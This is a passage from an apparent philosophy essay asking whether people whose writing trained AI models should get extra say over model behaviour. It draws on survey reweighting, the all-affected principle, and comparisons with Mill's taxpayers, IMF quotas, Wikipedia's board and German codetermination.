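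If contributors are a tenth of the world's population, 40% of group A contributed, compared with 2.5% of group B, so each contributor in B has to represent 40 people. A counsellor in Lahore who writes about interfaith marriages in English belongs to B, but she has probably had more schooling than most of the parents around her, and may well disagree with them about whether a daughter should obey her parents. Quadrupling the counsellor's vote gives Pakistan more weight, but gives none to the parents who disagree with her.

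The Indian Facebook survey had this problem. Yang and colleagues report that 74% of the sample had a college education, even after the organisers weighted the responses by age and gender. Increasing India's weight in a worldwide total would therefore have given more influence mainly to Indian graduates.

Reweighting can even make a result less accurate. Suppose that, in the same two groups, half of A supports the rule, both among contributors and overall, while support in B is 40% among contributors and 55% overall. The raw vote gives 48% and the reweighted vote 42%, but actual support across both groups is 54%. This could happen if the people in B who publish most are dissidents or emigrants who disagree with most of the group.

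An organiser could weight by more characteristics, such as education, religion and whether people live in a city, and this often helps. Bradley and colleagues point out that the Facebook survey in the United States didn't weight by education or race, which explains part of its error. But the Census Bureau's survey weighted by both, as well as by age, sex and state, and was still 14 points too high. People who answer a survey can differ from people of the same age, sex, race and education who don't, and the same could be true of people who write online.

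Weighting also needs accurate information about each contributor, and much of the relevant text comes from anonymous forum posters. Facebook knew far more about its users than a developer knows about the people who wrote the pages it scrapes, yet after weighting by gender, the Indian sample was 66% male, although men were 52% of adults. Yang and colleagues suggest that the weights relied on Facebook profiles, which didn't always match what respondents said about themselves. In India, people often share phones and accounts, and many deliberately give the wrong gender on their profiles.

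Ideally, each contributor's weight would be one divided by the probability that somebody like them contributes. Meng warns that estimates based on such weights are very sensitive to mistakes, because nobody knows the probabilities and a small error in a small probability changes the weight a lot. If the organiser puts an author's probability at 1% when it is really 2%, her vote counts twice as much as it should. Capping the largest weights limits the damage but restores some of the original imbalance.

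Reweighting can't correct for a group with no contributors, because there are no votes to weight. Few of the 2 billion people who are offline have published anything that a developer could scrape. Even if reweighting correctly estimated that 60% of people online favour a rule, support among everyone could be anywhere from 46% to 70% if nothing is known about the 24% of the world's population who are offline. An organiser could assume that people offline think like people online in the same countries, but couldn't test that assumption with contributors' votes.

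### The cost of unequal weights

Unequal weights also make a result less precise, because a few people's answers determine most of it. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing the number of respondents by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. In the example, 80% of contributors have a weight of 0.25 and 20% have a weight of 4. The average is 1 and the variance is 2.25, so the effective sample size is 1/3.25, or about 31%, of the number of contributors.

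If a developer surveyed 1,000 contributors drawn at random and reweighted their answers, chance would affect the result as much as it would in an unweighted survey of 308. That much random error might hide a close result. In a vote of 800 million contributors, reweighting would leave the equivalent of 246 million unweighted votes, so chance would hardly affect the outcome. The main problem in a mass vote would be the 13 points of remaining bias, and the 31% figure matters only for small surveys and committees of contributors.

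Meng's formula has a version for weighted groups that covers bias as well as chance. Uneven weights multiply the effect of any remaining correlation between contributing and opinion. With these weights and a tenth of the population contributing, the multiplier is about 1.9, so reweighting helps only if it cuts the correlation by almost half or more. The cut is large enough here, since the error falls from 31 points to 13. But even with 800 million people voting, the reweighted vote misses by as much as a random sample of 13 people typically would.

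Reweighting is also hard to reconcile with the reasons for giving contributors a say. If developers wronged every author by not asking permission, they wronged authors in A as much as those in B, so it is hard to explain why the consent of an author in A should count for a sixteenth as much. Reciprocity doesn't explain it either, unless each author in B happened to contribute sixteen times as much. Authors in B get the extra weight because they stand in for people in B who contributed nothing. An organiser who wants to know what those people think could ask a random sample of them instead.

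### Resembling people and speaking for them

Even if reweighting made the contributors' vote always match what everyone alive would have chosen, it wouldn't follow that contributors had the right to choose for everyone.

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. One is resemblance, as when a legislature has the same proportions of women, farmers and religious minorities as the country. Another is authorisation, where people give someone the right to act on their behalf. Pitkin thought that each captures only part of the idea. Representatives who resemble the public still have to work out what to do, and they may do it badly even if the public authorised them.

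The people who resemble a group are often not the people with the authority to act for it. A town may elect a mayor who is richer, older and better educated than most of its residents, and she can sign contracts for the town because they elected her. If a polling company picks 44 residents at random, they will probably resemble the town better than the mayor does, but they can't sign contracts for it unless the town's laws give them that power.

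Resemblance can still be a good reason to choose one representative over another. Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, argued in a 1999 article, *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, that resemblance helps most where a disadvantaged group distrusts the people who usually govern it, or where the group hasn't yet formed clear views on an issue. A representative who shares the group's experience may then notice things that others miss. The marriage rule seems to fit the second condition, since few families have a settled opinion on how a chatbot should advise them. But Mansbridge was writing about elected legislators, so resemblance supplemented the authority they had from being elected. She also warned against assuming that all women share an essential outlook and that any woman can therefore speak for the rest.

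Meng's formula measures only how closely a group resembles the population on one question at a time. A group may match the population closely on the marriage rule and be far off on how a model should discuss elections, because contributing may be related to one opinion and not the other. A correlation of zero would make the contributors' vote an accurate estimate of what people want, but it wouldn't give contributors permission to decide for everyone else, just as an accurate poll doesn't replace an election.

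Reweighting doesn't give contributors permission to represent others either. When a novelist in group B gets four votes, the people in B who didn't contribute haven't chosen her, can't tell her how to vote and can't replace her if she ignores them. Leaders elected by a guild would have authority from its members, but not from the mother or the daughter.

A group could also have authority without resembling the people it decides for. Suppose the people affected by the marriage rule voted to let novelists write it, perhaps because they trusted novelists to understand families. The novelists' unusual make-up would be a reason to doubt the voters' choice, but not the novelists' right to write the rule. That right would come from the vote, and a developer's use of their books as training data would add nothing to it.

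Better data about authors could only partly weaken the objection. A survey might find that authors and the public largely agree about how AI should behave, which would undermine premise 2. But it couldn't resolve the question in premise 4 of whether contributing to training data gives someone a stronger claim to decide than being affected by AI does.

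## Having contributed against being affected

According to Premise 4, being affected by a model is at least as good a reason to have a say as having helped to train it. Political philosophers have written a lot about the claims of affected people and hardly anything about the claims of contributors. Most of them also had states in mind rather than companies or software, so their principles need some adapting.

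### The boundary problem

A vote on which rule a chatbot follows when a mother asks about her daughter's marriage can't settle who should vote. A developer that asked only contributors whether non-contributors should vote too would already have assumed that contributors were the right people to ask, and one that asked everyone would have assumed that non-contributors should have a say. Lagerspetz (2015) points out in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that an earlier vote on who may take part only raises the same question about that vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

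In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) separates who should decide from how they should decide and what they should choose. Premise 4 is only about who should decide. A panel of novelists might think hard about the daughter's interests and pick the best rule for answering her mother, and still be the wrong people to decide.

Valentini discusses three general principles that theorists have offered for deciding who should have a say. The all-affected principle gives a say to all and only the people whom a decision affects. The mother and daughter therefore qualify, but the novelists qualify only if the rule affects them, whether or not their books are in the training data.

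Lagerspetz thinks that only harm can create a right to take part. A developer could use this view to deny families a say, because it will usually say that its rule helps them. Bengtson (2020), in a dissertation also called *Who Should Decide?*, argues that people who stand to benefit have a claim too. If well-off people ban smoking for the good of poorer smokers, the smokers may end up healthier, but other people have still controlled part of their lives. The same would be true of a mother who received excellent advice under a rule she had no part in choosing.

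The all-subjected principle gives a say to the people whom a decision binds, either because someone will punish them for disobeying or because the decision claims authority over them. It doesn't easily apply to the marriage rule, because a chatbot that suggests talking to a cleric doesn't threaten the mother or give her an order she has to obey. The principle fits better where an organisation uses a model to manage people. Bengtson argues that it covers workplaces as well as states, and gives the example of a low-skilled worker whose boss makes her take a weekly drug test at a time of mass unemployment. If an employer let a model set its staff's shifts, the staff would be subject to the model's rules even if they had never published anything.

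The affinity principle gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. The people who wrote a pretraining corpus barely qualify as a group, although programmers who have maintained a library together for years might. The principle might let each religious community set the marriage rule for its own families. The daughter would then depend on the votes of a community whose expectations she may want to leave behind. Valentini doubts that shared culture is in itself a reason to give people a say. She thinks it matters because voting works better among people who trust and understand one another.

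### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. Someone's stake is how much the options differ in their effect on how well her life goes, not just on her finances. Caring strongly about an issue isn't enough to give her a stake. If stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election, everyone should have an equal vote. If only one person has a stake, as with her own beliefs, she should decide alone. People with no stake should have no formal power.

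Brighouse and Fleurbaey support this with a theorem about choices between two options. If each person's vote is weighted by the difference the choice makes to her interests, and everyone votes for the option that serves her better, the option with the higher total benefit always wins.

| | Interests if the model stresses the daughter's choice | Interests if it explains the family's tradition | Weight of vote |
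|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Mother | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Each of three novelists | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Total for all five | 31 | 28.5 | |

The family's tradition wins four to one if votes are equal, but the daughter's choice wins 6 to 3.5 if they are weighted. Each weight is one person's share of the gap between the two totals, so the margin of 2.5 equals that gap.

The theorem also allows giving priority to people who are badly off. An organiser first transforms the scores with a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. Raising one person's score from 1 to 4 then counts as much as raising another's from 4 to 9.

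In practice nobody could measure interests this exactly, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer the principle as a guide. Each pair of options also needs its own weights, so choosing among three possible rules for answering the mother would require three sets. People would still need to vote, because a weight shows how much someone stands to gain or lose but not which option she prefers.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. They are responding to John Stuart Mill, who wanted to give educated people extra votes. A novelist would be making a similar argument if she said she deserved a vote because she understands families. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that an expert may have more influence than others if she persuades voters with good reasons. But they regard influence that comes from fame as illegitimate, so an author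 shouldn't get her way just because she is famous.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply the principle to private companies, and they doubt that the freedom to leave can replace having a say. The mother can switch to another chatbot if she dislikes the advice, but her daughter can't leave because she never joined the service.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey rely on a theory of social justice to measure stakes. People disagree about justice, and weighting votes by one theory would settle the disagreement before anyone voted. The weighting might also backfire, because a disadvantaged voter could help elect a president whose policies left him worse off, which would give him more weight at the next election.

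They add that the system would give someone who is slightly worse off than justice requires a larger stake than someone whose life plans depend on the decision. This seems to be a misreading, because in the theorem a person's weight depends on how much the two options differ for her. Someone the decision barely affects would get a small weight unless the function gave enormous priority to the worst-off. The objection about disagreement is harder to answer. To set the weights for the marriage rule, someone would have to judge how much a daughter's freedom counts against a family's religious life, which is much of what the vote is about.

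Angell and Huseby would weight each vote only by how much the decision affects the voter's interests, including how important those interests are to her. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. Equal votes defeat all three proposals, whereas weighted votes pass them all and give each person control over what matters most in her own life.

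The word "only" excludes contribution. A novelist and her neighbour would have equal votes on any rule that affected them equally. A publisher couldn't get a larger vote just by pointing to the money it might lose, because Angell and Huseby deny that the sum at stake shows how strong an interest is. But they assume the all-affected principle without defending it, so their formula shows what the principle implies for contributors but doesn't show that contributors are wrong to want more.

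### When nearly everyone is affected

The all-affected principle is hard to apply even in simple cases. Suppose a developer can afford to improve its model's advice on marriage in either Gujarati or Amharic. If it chooses Gujarati, Gujarati speakers get better answers and nothing changes for Amharic speakers. So if only people whose situation changes may vote on which language to choose, nobody can know who may vote until the vote is over.

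Robert Goodin, a political theorist, argued in 2007 that the principle must therefore include everyone whom any of the options might affect. But the developer could have spent the same money on almost anything, so the list of people to include keeps growing. Goodin accepted that, ideally, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Lagerspetz replies that the principle then can't show where one group of voters should end and another begin, which was what made it attractive. It also can't show which smaller group would be the best substitute when a worldwide vote is impossible.

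This is a serious problem for anyone drawing up an electoral roll, but less of one for premise 4, because a vote limited to contributors would exclude most of the people Goodin would include. However, if everyone's claim is equal, the daughter has no better claim than a stranger on another continent. The objection to contributor voice would lose much of its appeal without some way to give more weight to people with more at stake.

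Votes by people who aren't affected can also do harm. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, on which a million unaffected people may also vote. Goodin thinks the extra votes would do no harm, because people with no interest in the result would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. But if a million people vote by tossing a coin, one side will typically lead by roughly 1,000 votes, so the 1,000 affected people would lose about one time in six even if they all agreed.

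Real voters would probably do worse than coin flips. Lagerspetz expects them to vote according to old prejudices and their preferences about how other people should live. A contributor vote on the marriage rule carries the same risk, since many authors have firm opinions about other families' marriages.

### Why being affected should count at all

Being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a say in it. Valentini borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which several suitors want to marry the same woman. Her decision may hurt them deeply, but they have no say in it. Candidates for a university job also have no vote on whom the university hires, although they may have more at stake than anyone on the hiring committee.

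The mother's question involves two decisions. Her daughter alone should decide whom to marry, however much the mother cares. But her right to choose a husband doesn't let her decide how a chatbot answers every family that asks about such a marriage. Defenders of the all-affected principle can therefore say that it applies only to decisions that nobody has a prior right to make alone.

Valentini isn't satisfied with that restriction. Even when candidates have no vote, a university could reasonably let a whole department choose a new colleague or leave the choice to a small committee with outside experts. She concludes that no general principle settles who should decide, because it depends on the purpose of the activity, the other values involved and what is feasible.

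Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, consider five reasons why being affected might give someone a right to take part: taking part might protect her interests, let her govern herself, promote welfare, put her on equal terms with others, or simply be fair. They conclude that none of these reasons works. Miklosi (2012), in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, makes the related objection that arguments from affectedness don't properly explain what is wrong with being affected.

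Bengtson's dissertation sets out the argument about self-government. When people vote on a matter that each used to decide for herself, each gains a tiny share of control over many other people's lives but loses much of the control she had over her own, so she can end up less self-governing than before. A defender might reply that the group governs itself, but it would do so even if any one member had no vote, so this doesn't explain why she in particular must be included.

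These arguments weaken the case for contributor voice at least as much. An author who votes on the marriage rule gains a tiny share of control over other families' conversations but no more control over her own life. If the rule never affects her, the vote protects none of her interests. Giving her a vote would have to be justified by appeal to reciprocity or consent instead.

### Narrower versions of the principle

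Several authors in a 2024 collection of essays try to defend the all-affected principle by narrowing it. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, limits it to people's essential interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives. The more a decision affects those interests, the stronger the claim to be included. Someone who can't get a ticket to a new film has hardly any claim. Nozick's suitors have none, because letting them overrule a woman's choice of husband would violate her interest in governing her own life, which the principle protects.

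Warren also doesn't think that having a say always means having a vote. People can influence decisions through public argument, legal rights, advocacy groups or the ability to leave. So giving affected people a say doesn't require Goodin's worldwide electorate, although Warren admits that the arrangements needed would be complicated.

Warren's version gives the daughter a strong claim, because choosing a husband is a very clear case of governing one's own life. It gives people little claim over how often a chatbot uses exclamation marks. But it doesn't fully answer Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen. Identifying people's most important interests doesn't show that they need a say to protect them, since a good law or a considerate developer might also do so.

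Another version, from Hayward's *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*, fits AI values particularly well. She says people should have an equal part in shaping the collective norms that significantly affect them, and she wants theorists to look at relations of power instead of isolated decisions. The marriage rule is a standing norm, and the company that sets it has far more power over the conversation than the families do.

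Fung and Gray (2024) also suggest a much more modest use for the principle in their introduction to *The All-Affected Principle*. They would treat it as a tripwire. If a decision harms someone's important interests and she can't influence it, people should investigate, though they may find that the real fault is something else, such as a violation of her rights. A binding vote confined to contributors would immediately call for an investigation, because the daughter would have a great deal at stake and no influence. But this test can't determine whether her claim is stronger than an author's.

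### If the principle fails

Premise 4 could be true even if the all-affected principle were false. It requires only that affected people have at least as strong a claim as contributors, which would hold even if neither group had any claim. The objection would then depend on equal standing. A developer that gives some people binding votes on how its model treats others owes the rest a reason for leaving them out. If having contributed isn't a good reason, contributor voice favors authors arbitrarily.

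Bengtson reaches a view of this kind. He explores the idea that democracy is valuable because it is part of treating one another as equals, and that it should therefore include people who stand in the right social relations to each other. It isn't obvious that a novelist in Oslo and a mother in Lahore stand in such relations. They will never meet, although the novelist would help decide how an AI talks to the mother. Bengtson also thinks that relations between equals may sometimes allow unequal votes. Equal standing therefore creates a presumption against giving contributors extra votes, but a good enough reason could overcome it.

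Equal standing also does not imply that affected people must have votes. If Valentini is right, a small expert committee might be the best body to write the marriage rule, provided it took families' interests seriously. Someone who relies on equal standing alone could accept such a committee and still refuse to reserve seats for authors. The remaining question is whether having contributed is a good enough reason for unequal treatment, which is easiest to judge in cases where the people who contributed are not the same as the people affected.

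### Two neighbours and a blog

Two neighbours in Lahore might each have a daughter planning to marry outside the family's religion, and both might ask the same chatbot for advice. Its reply would matter equally to both families, even if the developer had trained it on one neighbour's blog about her own wedding and the other neighbour had never published anything.

It is hard to see why the blogger should have more say over the marriage rule. Her blog may have helped the model learn how people talk about weddings, and she may deserve thanks or money for that. But extra votes for her would reduce the influence of a neighbour who has just as much to lose. The two women would get equal votes under Angell and Huseby's formula, and also under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's if they were equally well off.

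The blogger might find a better argument in Valentini's discussion of the 2016 Brexit referendum. Valentini, an Italian citizen living in Britain, had no vote. This troubled her more than having no vote in that year's US presidential election, although she thought the presidency would probably affect her more. One reason she gives is that letting EU residents vote was feasible, while a worldwide vote for the US president wasn't. The other is that she had moved to Britain on the understanding that EU citizenship would protect her rights, and Britain was now changing the terms on its own.

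Many authors could say something similar. The blogger published for human readers, and a developer later put her words to a use she had no reason to expect. Valentini suggests that when the terms of a deal change, either everyone party to it should take part in the change, or the change should leave intact the rights of those excluded. On that view, the developer owed the blogger, but not her neighbour, a say in whether it trained on her blog. However, Valentini concedes that EU countries always had the right to leave, and a platform can likewise reply that its terms always allowed changes. Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns the use of the blog and gives neither woman extra power over the marriage rule.

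Even as a tie-breaker, contribution would bring back the skew that premise 1 describes if it were used worldwide. A lottery between equally suitable people would avoid this. The difference is hard to see when a panel has one seat left, and giving it to the blogger over an equally suitable neighbour would look harmless. But suppose the panel had 100 seats, and for each one the organisers had to choose between two equally affected people, only one of whom had contributed. The tie-breaker would fill all 100 seats with contributors, while a lottery would give them about 50.

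### A novelist who died in 1817

Jane Austen wrote six novels largely about who should marry whom. They are free online, so developers have very probably trained on them. Models must have learned more about marriage from her than from either neighbour, but she is dead, so no rule for answering the mother can affect her. If contributing were enough to earn a say, Austen would be entitled to one, and someone would have to exercise it on her behalf.

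This test separates having contributed from being affected only if dead people have no interests. In *Dead People and the All-Affected Principle* (2020), Bengtson argues that the principle includes them, because events after a person's death can harm her or change her legal position. Steve Jobs, for example, received 141 patents after he died, so Bengtson thinks a later decision about patent law would give him a claim to a say. A trustee could cast a dead person's vote by following instructions in a will.

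Bengtson reports that most philosophers think dead people can be harmed. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, has the impression that most people would say they can't be. Fruge argues that a person can have well-being even after death.

The example works whether or not Austen still has interests. If she does, they presumably concern her reputation and what happens to her books. A model that invented a new ending for *Persuasion* and passed it off as hers might affect those interests, but the marriage rule would not.

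Comparing Austen with infants suggests that contributing alone isn't enough to give someone a claim. A supporter of contributor voice could reply that Austen has a claim and simply can't use it. But infants can't vote either, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give an infant's share of power to trustees who looked after the child's interests. If a rule affected infants and nobody spoke for them, people would have reason to complain. It would be odd to make the same complaint about Austen when a developer chose the marriage rule, because she has nothing at stake in it.

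An author's wishes about her own work can matter after her death. If a writer who died last year had asked that nobody train a model on her diaries, a developer would have a reason not to use them. But her request wouldn't give her heirs any authority over what the developer's model told other families.

### The illustrator's two complaints

An illustrator loses commissions because her clients now use an image model trained on her pictures. She has contributed to the model and it has affected her, so her case alone can't show which fact matters. A second illustrator drew only for private clients and never put a picture online, but loses just as much income. A third finds her pictures in the training data, but has retired and loses nothing.

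An illustrator who works for private clients can lose income to an image model even if none of her pictures were used to train it. She has as much interest as anyone in rules that protect illustrators, such as a rule that the model must label its pictures as machine-made. A retired illustrator whose pictures were used can complain that nobody asked her permission or gave her credit, but she has little at stake in the labelling rule. This comparison suggests that the working illustrator's claim to a say in how the model behaves comes from her lost income.

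However, losing income to a competitor doesn't normally give anyone a say in how the competitor works. If the clients had left her for a cheaper illustrator, she would be in much the same position as Nozick's suitors. The image model differs from that illustrator in at least two ways. It may take work from a whole profession at once, which is a good reason for public rules that all illustrators help shape, even those who never put a picture online. The developer also used her pictures to build the product that replaced her.

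Contribution therefore matters here, though it didn't for the two neighbours, because it gives her a complaint that the illustrator with private clients lacks. That complaint is strongest if the developer sells pictures in her style under her name. But a rule against imitating named artists shouldn't protect only contributors. If the model had learned her style from fans who copied it, she could lose the same commissions and would need the same protection.

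### The role that contribution keeps

Contributing gives people a claim over how their own work is used, whether or not they are affected. The claim covers whether developers may train on the work, on what terms, and whether a model may reproduce it. The retired illustrator may refuse permission even if training would do her no harm, because the work is hers. For much the same reason, Valentini thinks a man called Marc should decide which charity gets his money. But giving the money away wouldn't entitle him to run the charity.

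Premise 4 is therefore too broad. It holds for rules about how a model treats other people, where having contributed doesn't strengthen a person's claim, even as a tiebreaker. But it is doubtful for decisions about how contributors' work is used, where a contributor may have a stronger claim than many of the people affected.

Some decisions involve both kinds of claim. Suppose people with a rare disease described their symptoms on a forum and now want a developer to leave their posts out of its next model. If one member withdrew her posts, the model's answers would hardly change, so the developer should do as she asks. If every member did, the model might learn far less about the disease, and patients who had never heard of the forum could get worse advice. Those patients' needs would be a good reason to ask the members to reconsider, or to offer them payment. If the members still refused,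 someone would have to weigh their right to refuse against the patients' health. The answer might depend on whether doctors could supply the same information.

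## Votes for contributors in other institutions

Contributor voice has precedents in institutions that give votes to people who contribute, and fewer votes or none to others who live with the results. Taxpayers, governments that fund an international lender, Wikipedia's volunteer editors and company employees have all had votes on roughly these terms. Some of these electorates are much easier to defend than others, mostly for reasons other than how closely they resemble the public.

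### Taxpayers

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that only people who pay some tax should elect the assembly that sets taxes. He wrote that those who pay nothing "have every motive to be lavish and none to economise", since they are spending other people's money. The rule wouldn't give more votes to people who paid more tax, so it works like a very low membership threshold for authors.

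The rule would have excluded fewer people than it seems to. Mill thought that nearly every labouring family in Britain already paid tax on tea, coffee or sugar but hardly noticed it. He therefore proposed to extend the vote by introducing a small direct tax on every adult, or an annual payment from each registered voter that would rise and fall with government spending. He expected manual labourers to make up most of the electorate as a result.

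He was harsher on people who received parish relief, the local support for the poor. They would have no vote until they had gone without relief for, say, five years. In his view, someone who depends on others for subsistence gives up the claim to equal rights with them in other respects. Bankrupts who hadn't paid their debts and people who persistently failed to pay their taxes would also lose the vote.

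The best objection to this exclusion comes from the same chapter. Mill observed that rulers have to consider the wishes of people who vote, but can choose whether to consider anyone else's and are usually too busy to do so. He also held that everyone has the same interest in good government and an "equal need of a voice in it". A man on parish relief depends on the authorities more than most people do, so the rule would take away his vote when he most needed its protection.

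Mill defended the exclusions as temporary and said they required only what everyone can do, or ought to be able to do. Whether that is true depends on wages and the size of the payment. Southern US states later charged poll taxes of a dollar or two a year, which kept many Black and poor white citizens from voting. The United States banned such taxes in federal elections in 1964. Britain stopped disqualifying people on poor relief in 1918, so there are no current figures for the electorate Mill described.

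His argument is also narrower than his rule. He limits the point about other people's pockets to "money matters", but an assembly that sets taxes usually also makes laws about marriage, crime and war. Under his rule, a man on relief would have no say in whether the army could conscript him, on the grounds that he might vote himself other people's money. The case for contributor voice has a similar gap when it moves from what a developer may do with a novel to a vote on its model's answer to the mother.

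### Governments that fund the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that are struggling to pay for imports or service their foreign debts. According to the IMF, it has 191 members. Each has a quota, which determines how much the country pays in and most of its voting power, and guides how much it may borrow. Under the IMF's founding treaty, every member also gets an equal number of basic votes. These make up about 5.5% of the total, so each country gets about 0.03% of the vote for being a member.

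*A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) compares countries' votes with their shares of the world economy, adjusted for differences in prices.

| Members | Share of IMF votes | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | Just over 40% |
| Emerging and developing economies | 40% | 60% |
| Japan | 6.14% | 3.5% |
| China | 6.08% | Over 18% |

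Advanced economies have only 15% of the world's people. Development Reimagined's *How can the IMF Quota System be Truly Reimagined* puts the combined quota of all African Union members at 5.2%. The United States has 16.5% of the IMF's votes, and changing how quotas are distributed requires 85%, so no change can pass without US support.

Every government has a vote, but those most likely to need a loan have some of the smallest quotas. Citizens of a borrowing country, who may lose a fuel subsidy or a public-sector job under the loan's terms, have no direct vote.

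One complaint about this system is that votes no longer match economic weight. China's share of world output at market prices rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), while its votes lagged far behind. China has been willing to pay more, and has done so in parts of the international lenders where extra money brings few or no extra votes. But although the system justifies votes by contribution, China can't enlarge its own quota without the consent of members who would lose influence, so the existing voters decide how much others may contribute.

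The other complaint is that borrowers have too little say, and a stricter link between votes and economic weight wouldn't help them. Colodenco and colleagues calculate that if members realigned every quota to fit the current formula, China would have 13.84% of the votes and the United States 13.99%, which would end the American veto. The poorest countries would lose quota share.

The IMF's defence is that it depends on members' money and cooperation. In its principles for future reform, the IMF (2026) stated that voice entails "both rights and responsibilities", including effective support for the institution. Governments that supply most of the money have a fair claim to help decide how much the IMF lends and how safely, and they might contribute less if borrowers controlled the lending. They have a weaker claim to decide how a borrower cuts its budget. In the same document, the IMF also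 calls for smaller "representation gaps" and protection for the poorest members' shares, so even officially it doesn't treat money as the only thing that counts.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the objections to giving China more votes concern what it might do with them, such as advance policies that conflict with American interests. These objections don't rest on China's contribution either.

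Reform has been slow. In the last review of quotas, in 2023, the IMF agreed to raise them all by 50% without redistributing any, and members now have until 15 November 2026 to consent, according to its *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The G-24 (2025), a group of developing countries, noted that work on realigning quota shares was behind schedule. The IEJ, a South African research institute, reports that the spring 2026 meetings ended without agreement on realignment.

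### Wikipedia's editors

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia and its sister sites, has a 12-member board, according to The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* (2025). Editors select six members by vote, the board appoints five for their expertise, and Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales has a permanent seat. To vote in recent elections, an editor has needed at least 300 edits in total and 20 in the months beforehand.

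Nearly 6,000 people from more than 180 projects voted in 2024, according to Meta-Wiki's *Preliminary results of the 2024 Wikimedia Foundation Board of Trustees elections* (2024). Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe (2025), in *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*, report that one of the two winners in 2025 had 2,258 votes when he secured his seat and the other started with 1,298. Wikipedia has hundreds of millions of readers, but neither reading it every day nor donating money earns anyone a vote.

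A familiar complaint is that too few editors are women or come from rural areas, but editors have recently complained more loudly about how the board narrows their choice of candidates. Kolbe, Soni and HaeB (2025) report in *The election that isn't* that 17 people applied in 2025, of whom 12 were eligible. Wikimedia's affiliated organisations cut the list to six, and the board then removed two more before voting began.

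*Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter rules for candidates that the board proposed in July 2026. Candidates would have to be fluent in English and have an account at least four years old. They would also need two years' experience in a listed post, such as membership of a committee that rules on editors' disputes, or a seat on the board of an organisation at least a tenth of the Foundation's size, so ordinary editors who hold no office couldn't stand. The board says such experience shows knowledge of the projects and an ability to work with volunteers. It has asked for comments and expects to refine the list.

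Both of those qualities matter in a trustee. But Wikipedia exists in more than 300 languages, and an English test would skew the candidates toward English speakers again, even if the voters were balanced. Contributors who are already unrepresentative of outsiders can also have leaders who don't represent them.

The case for leaving out readers is fairly good. Trustees appoint the chief executive, review annual plans and oversee the Foundation, but editors decide the content of articles by discussing it among themselves. Many of the board's decisions concern the software and support editors use. Readers can become editors, and because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse the text, a group that disliked the board could copy the encyclopedia and start a rival.

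This defence works less well for Abstract Wikipedia, a project the board approved in 2020 to give smaller language editions access to more articles. Kolbe and colleagues report that editors have been debating whether the Foundation should pause the project's spread to more languages or close it, partly because of doubts about its current state. A reader whose language has only a handful of active editors has a lot at stake, since she may get clumsy articles or none, but she has very few editors to speak for her.

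### Employees on company boards

In July 2026, a group of the Wikimedia Foundation's paid staff demanded that the Foundation recognise their union. The Foundation declined to do so voluntarily and asked for a secret ballot, which Wales said would protect employees from pressure. The union's supporters replied that a delay would give management time to campaign against it. Neither side argued that staff should first show that they resemble Wikipedia's readers. A union bargains mainly over its members' pay and working conditions, so its members' views are the ones that matter.

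Workers in larger German companies have representatives on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Under the Codetermination Act of 1976, these representatives hold half the seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees. The board has 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on the workforce's size. The shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has an extra vote if the board ties twice. In companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the board under a separate law.

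Customers, suppliers and people who live beside the factory have no vote, and neither do employees of foreign subsidiaries. A shareholder of TUI, a German travel company, challenged the exclusion of foreign employees, but in 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a country may limit such voting rights to workers on its own territory. TUI had about 50,000 employees, of whom some 10,000 worked in Germany, so about four fifths of its staff had no vote for the employee representatives on its board.

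Unrepresentativeness is a serious complaint here because those representatives might vote to close a hotel in Spain and keep an office open in Hanover. The Spanish staff are workers in the same company, and the seats are supposed to give workers a voice. By contrast, it would be strange to complain that the German staff take fewer package holidays than TUI's customers, because the staff don't claim to speak for holidaymakers.

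Employers complained instead that the 1976 law took away shareholders' control of their own property. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected this in 1979, in part because the extra vote left shareholders with the last word. Employees' seats therefore give them a strong voice without letting them outvote everyone else.

Boards also make decisions that matter more to customers than to staff. If a carmaker's board had to decide whether to recall cars with faulty brakes, the workers on it might vote against the recall to protect their jobs, and drivers would have no seat. Safety regulators and courts protect drivers instead, and nobody proposes to abolish either because workers sit on the board.

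### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

| Electorate | Left out or weakly represented | Whose conditions the vote mostly decides | Whether outsiders can join or leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's taxpayers | People on parish relief | Everyone's, except on narrow questions of tax | They could join after some years but could hardly leave the country |
| IMF members, by quota | Poor countries that borrow | Lenders' on contributions, borrowers' on loan terms | A larger quota needs other members' consent, and a country in crisis has few other lenders |
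| Wikipedia's editors | Readers | Mostly editors' | Readers can join with time and effort, and can read something else |
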